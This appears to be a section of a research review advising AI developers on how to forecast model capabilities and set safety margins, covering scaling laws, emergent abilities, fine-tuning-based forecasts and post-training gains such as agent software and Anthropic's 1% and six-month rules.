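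Researchers also disagree about how much loss reveals about ability in general. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, and its own checks on a few easy tasks supported this. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) found exceptions in which smaller models outscored larger ones with the same loss. It also found that changing how the learning rate fell during training changed scores on school mathematics even where the loss was equal. For setting a safety margin, this dispute matters less than the condition that the models share the same training data, because a developer will rarely train its next model on exactly the same text as its last.

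Task scores often don't follow a predictable path. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them (39%). As loss improved, scores on the other 28 got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

The 39% figure depends partly on a strict standard. The researchers counted a task as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task whose scores stay flat and then climb steeply fails that test, though a method designed for S-shaped curves might still forecast them. The researchers also say better techniques might overcome the difficulty.

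They also compared two research teams' results on ten tasks that both had used, with some of the same training data. On three of the ten, the trend differed between the teams. On one set of common-sense questions, one team's scores rose steadily while the other's moved up and down. The teams had used different model designs and question formats, and one had offered fewer answer options. A developer therefore can't assume that another laboratory's scaling law for a task applies to its own models.

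### Four ways to improve the forecast

The simplest improvement is to skip the loss. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, related scores directly to compute with a law that has only two fitted values, A and α:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions the model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing, and C is the training compute. The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to the smaller runs and used it to forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law missed by 1.5 points on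 average, while methods that first forecast the loss and then predicted scores from it missed by 4.4 to 4.7, because errors in the loss forecast carried over into the scores.

These results come from favourable conditions. Every run in the main test used 20 tokens per parameter and the same training recipe, and the researchers excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above guessing from the fit. They tested only base models, before any post-training, and did not calculate uncertainty ranges for their forecasts.

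Xu and colleagues kept the link to compute but stopped treating a benchmark as a single thing. Their method has four stages:

1. They gave each question 100 times to each of eight small models and recorded how often each model got it right.
2. They grouped questions on which success rose with model size in a similar way.
3. They fitted a curve to each group, discarded the groups with no usable trend, and extended the remaining curves to the large model.
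4. They converted the forecast for the usable questions into one for the whole benchmark, using results from existing models.

They then forecast the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. The average error was 1.55 points and the largest was 2.68. Forecasting the scores from the loss instead gave an average error of 5.29 points and a largest error of 9.39.

A developer should not expect errors that small on its own next model. All eight came from a single large model, so if that model followed the trend closely, all eight would be small. When Xu and colleagues applied groups from their original models to a model with a different design (a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token), the average error doubled to 3.11 points and the largest reached 8.11. Replacing their grouping algorithm with a standard one also roughly doubled the average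 error on the 70-billion-parameter model. On one benchmark of varied reasoning problems, only 53% of the questions had a usable trend. The forecast assumed that performance on the rest would change along with performance on those questions, which is risky if the hard questions are the ones that matter for safety.

Most methods forecast poorly on the hardest questions because small models get all of them wrong, so their scores show no trend to extend. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford solved this in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) by giving the small models help. They revealed part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each word of the answer. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, so the team could fit one formula to both compute and help, and use it to forecast how a large model would perform with no help.

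They tested this on GSM8K, using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the score of one trained with 1,000 times as much. The large model scored 25.9%. The forecast with hints was within 3 points, while a standard scaling law's forecast was 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the standard law's error by only one point. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. The researchers chose cases in which some models scored zero without hints and others did not, so the 21-point error applies to hard forecasts, not typical ones. But these hard cases are the relevant ones for a developer worried about an ability that its current models lack.

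*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the source of the 39% figure, replaces the formula with a small neural network trained on the records of 144 openly published training runs. The network forecast scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic (S-shaped) curves. The network needs results from the first 20% of a run, so a developer can use it only once training is under way.

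The 3.56-point error can help a developer set a margin even before training. Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves each model's true loss, so none of that error came from forecasting the loss. A developer that could forecast loss perfectly would therefore still need a margin for predicting scores from loss. The curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on new runs of familiar ones.

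### How good could a model at this budget be?

These methods produce a best estimate for one model made in one way, but a developer setting a margin also needs to know how much better the model could turn out. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected benchmark scores for about 7,000 post-trained models and estimated the score that 98% of models fall below at each amount of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the estimate was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

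To test whether the estimates held up over time, they divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted a curve to one period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result, but even a 2-point shortfall matters, because if 96% of new models fall below the curve instead of 98%, twice as many as expected are above it.

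Newer models kept exceeding the mathematics curve, and at the high-compute end it was still rising among models released up to March 2026. In a related analysis, the 0.98 quantile for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest mathematics problems over the whole period. Some of that rise may reflect longer training at the same size, but a developer that had relied on the early figure would have underestimated the later one by 91 percentage points.

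Zhang and colleagues tested their curves on later models only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered. Their results therefore show how well the estimates hold up over time, not whether they extend to larger training runs. The quantile also describes a mixed population that includes many carelessly trained or specialised models. A leading developer would expect its model to be near the top of that population, so the field's 0.98 quantile may be closer to the developer's best estimate than to its worst case.

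### How to state the forecast and its error

When setting a safety margin, a developer should use an upper quantile of its own forecast distribution, because the model will exceed the developer's best estimate about half the time. Most published forecast errors are averages that ignore whether the forecast was too high or too low, so they need to be converted. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, an average error of 2 points means a standard deviation of about 2.5 points and a 5% chance that the model beats its forecast by more than 4.1 points. With an average error of 5.3 points, that threshold rises to about 11 points. If past forecasts have mostly been too low, the developer should correct for that first.

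The developer should measure the forecast's error on larger models that it left out of the fit, because a curve that fits the smaller models well can still be wrong about larger ones. On one of Apple's benchmarks, a method that predicted the score by way of the loss fitted the small models better than a direct formula did, but forecast the large ones less accurately. A developer planning a run at 10 times the compute of its last model can first test its forecasting method on that last model. It fits the method only to models with at most a tenth of the last model's compute, then compares the forecast with the actual score. It can then repeat the test on the model before.

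A developer will have only a handful of past forecast errors, which limits what anyone can conclude from them. If a developer has made n comparable forecasts, the chance that the next one will be worse than all of them is 1 in n + 1. With four past forecasts, the next one therefore has a 20% chance of exceeding the largest past error. Lowering that chance to 5% would take nineteen past forecasts. Testing each model on more benchmarks adds less information than it appears to, because a model that is unexpectedly good at one task is probably unexpectedly good at others.

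The error should be reported with the distance of the extrapolation, since an error measured over a factor of 6.7 is no guide to a forecast over a factor of 100. Zhao and Ren explain that, for loss, uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast goes. The same is true of the Apple law at low scores. Suppose the last model scored 5% on a test and the developer can't tell whether the exponent α is 0.20 or 0.25. The two values give scores of 15% and 19% at 10 times the compute, and 30% and 39% at 100 times.

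A margin expressed as a ratio also requires converting points into compute, and the exchange rate varies along the scale. Take the Apple law with α at 0.20:

| Forecast score | Actual score | Equivalent error in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 55.6% | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 92% | 3.2 times |

A forecast error of 5.6 points, like the Apple researchers' error on GSM8K, would use up most of a safety factor of 3. Near the top of a test, an error of 2 points would use up all of it. A developer should therefore forecast performance on a test that it expects to be difficult for the new model, because otherwise it may not notice a large error.

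A complete forecast could read as follows. At 10 times the compute of the last model, the new model should score 48% on a named test, with a 5% chance of scoring above 61%. The method has been tested on four earlier models, across compute increases of 8 to 12 times, and its largest error was a forecast 9 points too low. The forecast assumes the same training data, post-training and elicitation effort. The developer should record all this before the run starts and state whether the safety margin is measured from 48% or 61%, so that nobody allows for the same error twice or assumes that someone else has allowed for it.

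### Few forecasts concern dangerous capabilities

No published study has tested any of the forecasting methods described here on a dangerous capability, such as helping someone produce a pathogen or break into a computer network. The researchers tested them on school mathematics, science questions, common sense, general knowledge and short programming problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues name dangerous capabilities as a reason to want better forecasts, but they tested their method on mathematics and a set of very hard academic questions.

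There are practical reasons for this. The most direct way to measure a danger is to see how much a model helps real people with a harmful task, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that such studies can take months while new models appear from week to week. It proposes estimating this help, known as uplift, from ordinary benchmark scores:

U ≈ β₁ × (score 1) + β₂ × (score 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights β from models that had already been through human trials. They could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores, and run another trial if the estimate passed a set level. For a model that did not exist yet, the scores would be forecasts, so the estimate would contain errors from both forecasting the scores and converting them to uplift. With only a few human trials, they could not estimate many weights reliably.

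Hints might help with abilities that small models lack, but van Adrichem and colleagues' methods need correct worked solutions. For a test about biological weapons, someone would have to write those solutions and give them to the models. Another approach is to look inside a model for early signs of an ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) acknowledges that no one has shown this to work for frontier models, and that most capabilities of concern have no known early sign.

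For now, a developer can forecast performance on a harmless substitute, such as a test of advanced biology, and check on its existing models how closely the substitute tracks the dangerous ability. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this approach. Across their six benchmarks, three underlying factors explained about 95% of the differences between models, and only one, a general factor, clearly rose with compute. A dangerous ability that depends mostly on the general factor should be about as predictable as ordinary test scores, but one that depends on particular training data or a specialised skill could be much less predictable and would then need a larger allowance for error.

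## Allow for abilities that appear suddenly

Sometimes the smaller models in a series all score no better than guessing on a task, and then a larger one does it well. Researchers call an ability that appears this way emergent. If the ability is dangerous, the developer can't predict it from the last model's scores. A margin based on past forecast errors may not allow for it either, because those errors mostly come from tasks on which the models were already improving.

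Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether these jumps are real or come from how people score the tests, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The safety margin depends on whether better scoring would have revealed a jump in advance or nothing would have.

### The first reports

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability, which is one that smaller models lack and larger models have. It collects dozens of examples. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, three families of models did no better than guessing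 up to about 10^22 FLOP, but much better at 3 to 5 × 10^23.

In one of their cases, GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that processes text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test without any such change, using roughly ten times as much training compute. A developer who relied on the GPT-3 developers' explanation would have expected PaLM to fail too.

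Elicitation methods can also start working suddenly. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering did not beat ordinary prompting until models were trained with about 10^23 FLOP. A developer that drops a method because it did nothing for the last model may underestimate what the next model can do.

The compute figures in these examples aren't useful as warning levels for other models. Wei and colleagues stressed that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, and that better training data can lower it.

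### All-or-nothing scoring

The best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), argued that many reported jumps came from how the tests were scored. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so they hide partial progress.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole task with probability p^10.

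| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Imagine four successive models that get 50%, 65%, 80% and 95% of the steps right, a gain of 15 points each time. But on a test of 100 complete tasks, they would score about 0, 1, 11 and 60. Someone who looked only at complete tasks would see almost no ability in the first two models and a large jump at the end.

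Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by giving GPT-3 models multiplication and addition problems and counting how many symbols in each answer were wrong, instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. Measured this way, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made the test much longer and found that even the small models sometimes got a completely correct answer, which the original test had been too short to detect.

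The researchers then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks where many of the reported jumps came from. More than 92% of these jumps appeared under two scoring rules, which gave credit only for an exact match with the correct answer or for choosing the right option. When the researchers took tasks on which LaMDA had jumped and instead scored the probabilities it gave to each option, the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image models, which had not been known to show them, by giving credit only when a model classified several images in a row correctly.

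This is good evidence that scoring can produce a jump, but weaker evidence that it produced all of them. The 92% figure describes which scoring rules people were using when they saw jumps, not how many jumps would disappear under another rule. The researchers could rescore only a few families of models because the outputs of the others were private. They wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

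Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of the effect. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave steadily higher probabilities to the right answers as their size increased, while their scores stayed near chance. But the researchers could not tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise.

### Why better scoring does not remove the danger

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, said in a heading to its report on the 2023 work that artificial general intelligence "will be foreseeable". That follows from the work only if someone is measuring the right thing beforehand.

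The harm may also depend on completing the whole task. A person who gets nine of ten steps right in making a pathogen may end up with nothing dangerous. If so, the danger itself rises from 11% to 60% when success at each step goes from 80% to 95%, even if progress on the steps is smooth. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, that what people care about may be all or nothing in many practical and policy settings. A developer therefore needs to measure success at each step to forecast progress, and success at the whole task to judge the danger.

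Converting a forecast of step success into a forecast of task success magnifies errors. If the developer forecasts 90% success at each step, it expects the model to complete 35% of ten-step tasks. If the true figure is 93%, the model completes 48%, so an error of 3 percentage points becomes an error of 13. The developer should convert a high estimate of step success, because converting the best estimate and then adding a few points will give too small an allowance.

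The formula can also be badly wrong because real steps are not independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge about their own version. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time but its failures all fall in the same attempts, perhaps because it either understands a problem or doesn't, it would complete 80% of the tasks, not 11%. The formula also leaves out retries. If a user can tell when a step has failed and try it once more, success at each step rises from 80% to 96%, and success at all ten steps rises from 11% to 66%. Before using p^10 in a forecast, a developer should run some complete attempts on its existing models, with retries allowed, and compare the results with the formula.

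### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Other researchers found jumps that better scoring did not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared test scores with each model's loss instead of its size. Models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on all twelve tests.

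On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were two collections of exam questions and the English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K school mathematics problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the exams with two smoother measures: the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. The tipping point remained under both. The Brier score did improve before the tipping point, but only because the models were learning to guess more evenly. It got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25% without reading the question. This slightly weakens the 2023 result on LaMDA, which also relied on the Brier score, because a smooth curve on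 that measure doesn't prove that a model was gradually learning the task.

A developer could forecast the loss of such a model perfectly and still fail to predict the change in its abilities. Suppose that a model of unlimited size and training would have a loss of 1.6, and that the developer's last model reached 2.4. If ten times the compute removes 29% of the difference, as in the earlier example of a scaling law, the next model will have a loss of 2.17. That model will no longer be guessing, as the last one was, even though its loss will have fallen only as much as the scaling law predicted.

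Scores rose gradually once loss fell below 2.2, so a model just past that tipping point did only slightly better than chance. A developer that trains one model for every tenfold increase in compute might still see a sudden jump, because it has no models in between. The 2.2 threshold applies only to models trained on similar text, since losses on different text are not comparable. Du and colleagues warn that larger models will not necessarily have further tipping points.

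### The same model can succeed or fail by chance

All these studies treat the scale at which an ability appears as knowable in principle, but more recent work suggests that this scale depends partly on luck. Training starts from random weights and uses examples in a random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. Developers usually train only one model at full size, so they see the result of only one seed.

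In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained very small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, apart from one abrupt change between two layers and three. The researchers interpret that change as marking the minimum size at which a model can learn the task.

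The most common result, by contrast, switched abruptly from failure to success at a larger size. Some smaller models could do the task, but anyone who trained only one model of each size would probably have seen a jump at that size and concluded that smaller models could not. On a similar counting task, one seed gave a smooth improvement with size and another gave a sudden one.

The two groups remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure based on the model's loss, so the scoring method had not created them.

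Training hundreds of large models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers imitated it with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly all the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them did about as well as guessing or better. With a larger model of 1.5 billion parameters, 10% was enough to reach that level in every run.

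Across the 80 models, the loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster with no such split, so an accurate forecast of the loss could not have been used to predict which group a model would fall into.

The Qwen result is a limited guide to dangerous abilities. Models in the lower group failed largely because they had not learned to answer in multiple-choice format, and resetting a few layers differs from training a new model. But the format problem is also a reason for caution, because a model that lacks one small skill a test requires can score zero and appear to know nothing about the subject.

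### What changes inside the model

If chance determines whether a model learns a skill, there should be a moment during training when the model learns it. Researchers had seen such moments before. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a 2022 analysis of 34 small models. Early in training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using information from earlier in a text. Induction heads formed at the same time. These are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next again.

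In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked for abilities that appear suddenly across many seeds. They used Pythia, a set of openly published models with copies saved throughout training, and studied five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models learned it at 160 million parameters and at 410 million, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

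For each model that succeeded, the researchers tracked the probability it gave to the correct next token. This measure is continuous, so it should have shown any gradual improvement. Instead, the probability stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The copies are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step run, so the jump took less than 1% of training.

At the same moment, the model's attention patterns changed. Attention determines which earlier tokens a model uses to predict the next one. A network has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention roughly evenly over the text. Afterwards, they concentrated it on the few tokens that mattered, such as the previous number in the sequence and its earlier occurrence.

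To test whether the attention patterns caused the jump, the researchers copied the patterns of 16 heads from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. This alone gave the earlier model most of the ability. The earlier model therefore already had most of what the task required, but its attention was not on the right part of the input. The researchers found similar results on three more tasks, including one that requires working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

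They then built artificial tasks to find out what makes a pattern hard to learn. In one task, the pattern was always simple but took much longer to learn in longer sequences, and at the greatest length the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct pattern, the models learned the task almost immediately. An alternative to the standard network design learned one artificial task about ten times faster but did worse on the other. A developer that changes its architecture should therefore not assume that abilities will appear at the same scale as before.

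These models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether the findings apply to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. They and Zhao and colleagues both found that success becomes more reliable as models grow. Luck should therefore matter little for abilities that models of a given size learn easily and most for abilities they can only just learn, which are the ones for which a developer needs a margin.

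The Pythia results also suggest how progress can be both smooth and sudden. If a model learns thousands of small skills, each abruptly and at a different time, its average loss will still fall smoothly. Its performance on a dangerous task that draws on hundreds of these skills should then improve gradually, but a task for which it lacks only one skill could become possible very quickly. A developer can look for the second case by checking why its current model fails. Repeated failures at the same step are more worrying than failures spread across many steps, because learning one skill could fix them all.

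### Foreseeing an ability by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability from models that did not yet have it. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and that more examples bring it forward further. They used this to estimate when it would appear with no fine-tuning at all:

1. They took saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters from different points in its training. Given only a few examples in the prompt, all of them performed at or near chance.
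2. They fine-tuned these copies on different numbers of examples.
3. For each number of examples, D, they estimated the loss, E, at which scores began to rise.
4. They fitted a formula, E = k × (log D)^α + c, and used it to calculate E for the handful of examples that a prompt contains.

They checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same series. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared, and often closer.

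Snell and colleagues then left out the later copies to see how far ahead the method worked. It could predict the ability in models with up to 4.3 times as much compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a common-sense test. They note that this falls far short of ordinary scaling laws, which have worked over a factor of 1,000 for tasks on which small models already do better than chance.

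An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues made another forecast for a set of difficult programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored almost zero. They estimated that the ability would appear at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss would make the estimated size wrong by a factor of more than two. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to check the forecast.

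The researchers tested the method on models that differed only in size and amount of training, and they warn that it may fail for models with a different design or training method. It may also fail for agents, which must combine many skills, because fine-tuning on a limited set of examples often does little for a model's general abilities.

The hints described earlier, from van Adrichem and colleagues, give much earlier warning of an ability than fine-tuning does. On GSM8K, models below about 10^22 FLOP scored almost nothing without help. When shown half the words of a worked solution, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scored above 7%, so progress became visible at about a thousandth of the compute. The formula the researchers fitted has a flat floor followed by an S-shaped rise, so it can represent an ability that is undetectable until a certain scale.

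The study included only cases in which some models succeeded without hints, so its main results provide little evidence about false alarms. A developer using hints would want to know how often they predict an ability that then fails to appear.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and two American universities, addresses software agents, which Snell and colleagues had identified as a possible weak point. Many base models cannot reliably write the commands an agent uses to operate its tools, so they fail complete programming tasks whatever else they can do. The researchers therefore assessed base models using records of successful work by post-trained agents. Across ten pairs of models, their rankings of the base models closely matched how well the post-trained versions did on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A developer could use such a ranking to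 predict which of its base models is likely to become the best agent, but not whether that agent will cross a capability threshold.

Fine-tuning also tests for danger directly. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples brings out a harmful ability in the current model, anyone who steals the weights can do the same. For a safeguard against theft, the ability therefore counts as already present, and when it would appear without fine-tuning matters much less.

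### What to add to the margin

Which allowance a developer needs depends on what it sees when it tests its existing models on the steps of a dangerous task.

If success at each step has been rising steadily, the scoring explanation fits, and the developer should forecast step success, which is the smoother measure. The developer then takes a high estimate from that forecast, converts it into success at the whole task, and compares the result with the safeguard limit. This method doesn't need a separate allowance for a jump on that task, because the conversion already accounts for it.

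If models of the same size differ from seed to seed, the developer needs to forecast a wider spread of scores, and the average forecast becomes misleading. Suppose the next model has a 10% chance of learning an ability and scoring about 70%. Otherwise, it will score zero. The average is 7%, a score that no model would get. If the developer wants the model to have no more than a 5% chance of exceeding the forecast, it has to measure the margin from about 70%. For any ability that the model has more than a 5% chance of learning, the developer has to measure the margin from the score the model would get if it learned the ability.

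A developer can't train its largest model ten times to see whether results on a task fall into two groups, but it can train ten small ones. If each used a thousandth of the compute planned for the main run, together they would use 1% of it. This only works for tasks that small models can sometimes learn.

The hardest case is a task on which every model performs at chance, even with a smoother measure, fine-tuning and hints. With no curve to extend, the developer has to estimate separately how likely the next model is to make a large jump. Its own history is the best place to start. It can list earlier tests on which a model was at chance and count how often the next model, after a similar increase in compute, did much better. If that happened in none of ten cases, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater, because several tests of the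 same model are not independent. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, four of twelve tasks stayed at chance and then improved sharply, so the pattern is not rare. Most of those four were harder than the other tasks, though, and the dangerous tasks on a developer's list may be harder still.

The developer should keep the probability that an ability appears suddenly separate from its ordinary forecast error. A somewhat wider margin covers most ordinary errors, but a model that gains a whole new ability may exceed the safeguard limit by too much for the wider margin to help.

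Testing partway through the run can reduce the probability. Snell and colleagues used copies saved during training, so a developer could apply their method to its own unfinished model. If the full run will use 10 times the last model's compute and fine-tuning can foresee an ability four times ahead in compute, the developer can predict whether the finished model will have it once the run reaches 2.5 times the last model's compute. If fine-tuning can foresee the ability only 1.9 times ahead, the developer has to wait until the run reaches 5.3 times, when more than half of its compute has been used.

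## Allow for gains after pretraining and for faster progress

A test at the end of pretraining measures what a model can do that day with the tools the testers gave it. People keep improving the model afterwards, so the result is a lower bound on the capability the safeguard will have to withstand. The margin therefore needs an allowance for later gains. It also has to last until the developer has stronger safeguards, and faster progress from one model to the next uses up the margin sooner.

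### What people can add to a finished model

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to plan and to correct its own mistakes. Fine-tuning can add a specialised skill or remove the habit of refusing. Tools supply what the model lacks, such as up-to-date information. Agent software lets the model run a program, read the error message and try again. A user can also get more from the same model than the testers did by giving it longer to think. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts and the user can recognise a correct answer, ten attempts raise the chance of success to about 40%.

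Agent software alone can make a large difference to a model's score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software. With a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages per attempt, the model solved about 33% of the problems. The best public agent known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Such agents typically use more computation and prompts written for the particular test. If a developer had trusted its safeguard up to a score of 50% and tested only the simple agent, it would have calculated a margin of 17 points, although the model could already score 12 points above the limit with better software.

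The size of the allowance depends on who can make the improvements. Customers can change their prompts, tools and agent software without telling the developer, and can often pay for more thinking time. They can run reinforcement learning on the weights only if the developer offers that as a service. The developer can run it too, but can test the result before releasing it. Someone who steals the weights can make all of these improvements, so a margin against theft needs the largest allowance.

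### Compute-equivalent gain

To include these improvements in a safety factor, a developer has to express them in terms of training compute. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed measuring a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance as much as the technique does. Suppose better agent software raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. Under the Apple researchers' scaling law, with an exponent of 0.20, a developer would need about 8.5 times the training compute to get the same increase, so the compute-equivalent gain is about 8.5.

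Davidson and colleagues surveyed five kinds of techniques: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. Most improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. When a technique needed fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Any one of these gains would exceed a safety factor of 3.

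The researchers calculated these figures from other people's published results. Each figure applies only to tasks that the technique helps with. A web browser, for example, helps a lot with questions about recent events but little with algebra. A developer also cannot simply multiply the gains together, because two techniques may fix the same mistakes. It should exclude any improvements it already used in its tests, to avoid counting them twice.

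### The 1% rule and the six-month rule

Anthropic has tried two ways of allowing for later gains. The first was the 1% rule in its 2023 policy, which counted abilities that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. For a model that cost $500 million to train, that meant less than $5 million. Anthropic noted that an attacker could almost certainly remove a model's safety training within such a budget, so a model's refusals did not justify putting it in a lower risk class.

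A percentage of the training cost is an odd measure of what an attacker can afford. One percent is $100,000 for a $10 million model and $5 million for a $500 million model, but a criminal group's budget does not grow because the developer spent more. The rule could also miss gains from the developer's own reinforcement learning, if the developer spends more than that share on it.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because new research can make a specific testing method outdated. The October 2024 revision also introduced the six-month rule, which required the company to repeat its full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*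 (2025) kept this rule. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones.

Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no way to measure the improvements made after pretraining. It defined effective compute by the performance of pretrained models, so that measure would not rise when someone wrote better agent software.

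The 1% rule raises the estimate of what a model can do today, and the six-month rule limits how long a company may rely on that estimate. A retest finds a gain only after it happens, so in 2025 Anthropic also required headroom for gains between tests. It had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in techniques available to a moderately resourced group. The headroom allowed for improvements made by customers who fine-tuned the model through Anthropic's products and by thieves who stole it after the test. Anthropic asked its staff only for informal forecasts of these effects.

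Neither rule helps much once someone has stolen the weights, because the developer cannot add filters to the thief's copy. The six-month rule also assumes that six months always bring the same amount of improvement, which stops being true when progress speeds up.

A developer can estimate these gains by retesting an old model with new methods. If last year's model scored 40% with the agent software of the time and scores 55% with today's, a year of better software added 15 points, the same gain as using 8.5 times the compute in the earlier example. Repeating this for several old models would show how much the yearly gain varies. The method leaves out techniques that nobody has invented yet, and old models may benefit less from new software than a new model will.

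### Forecasts of agents for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also tried to forecast how well agents would perform. They did the work with Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and published it in February 2025. They compared six methods, each starting from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two methods predicted a benchmark score directly. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability and then used it to predict the score. That measure was either a combination of several benchmark results or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers.

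To test the methods, the researchers used 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to older models and forecasting newer ones. These are the errors for the best models of their time, in percentage points (root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight):

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through combined benchmarks | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |
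| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |

Pimpale and colleagues chose the method that predicts Elo from release date and then score from Elo. It came second, but the data it needs are public for nearly all leading models, whereas companies now seldom disclose training compute. Release date probably works well because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. But a forecast based on dates assumes that progress will continue at the same pace.

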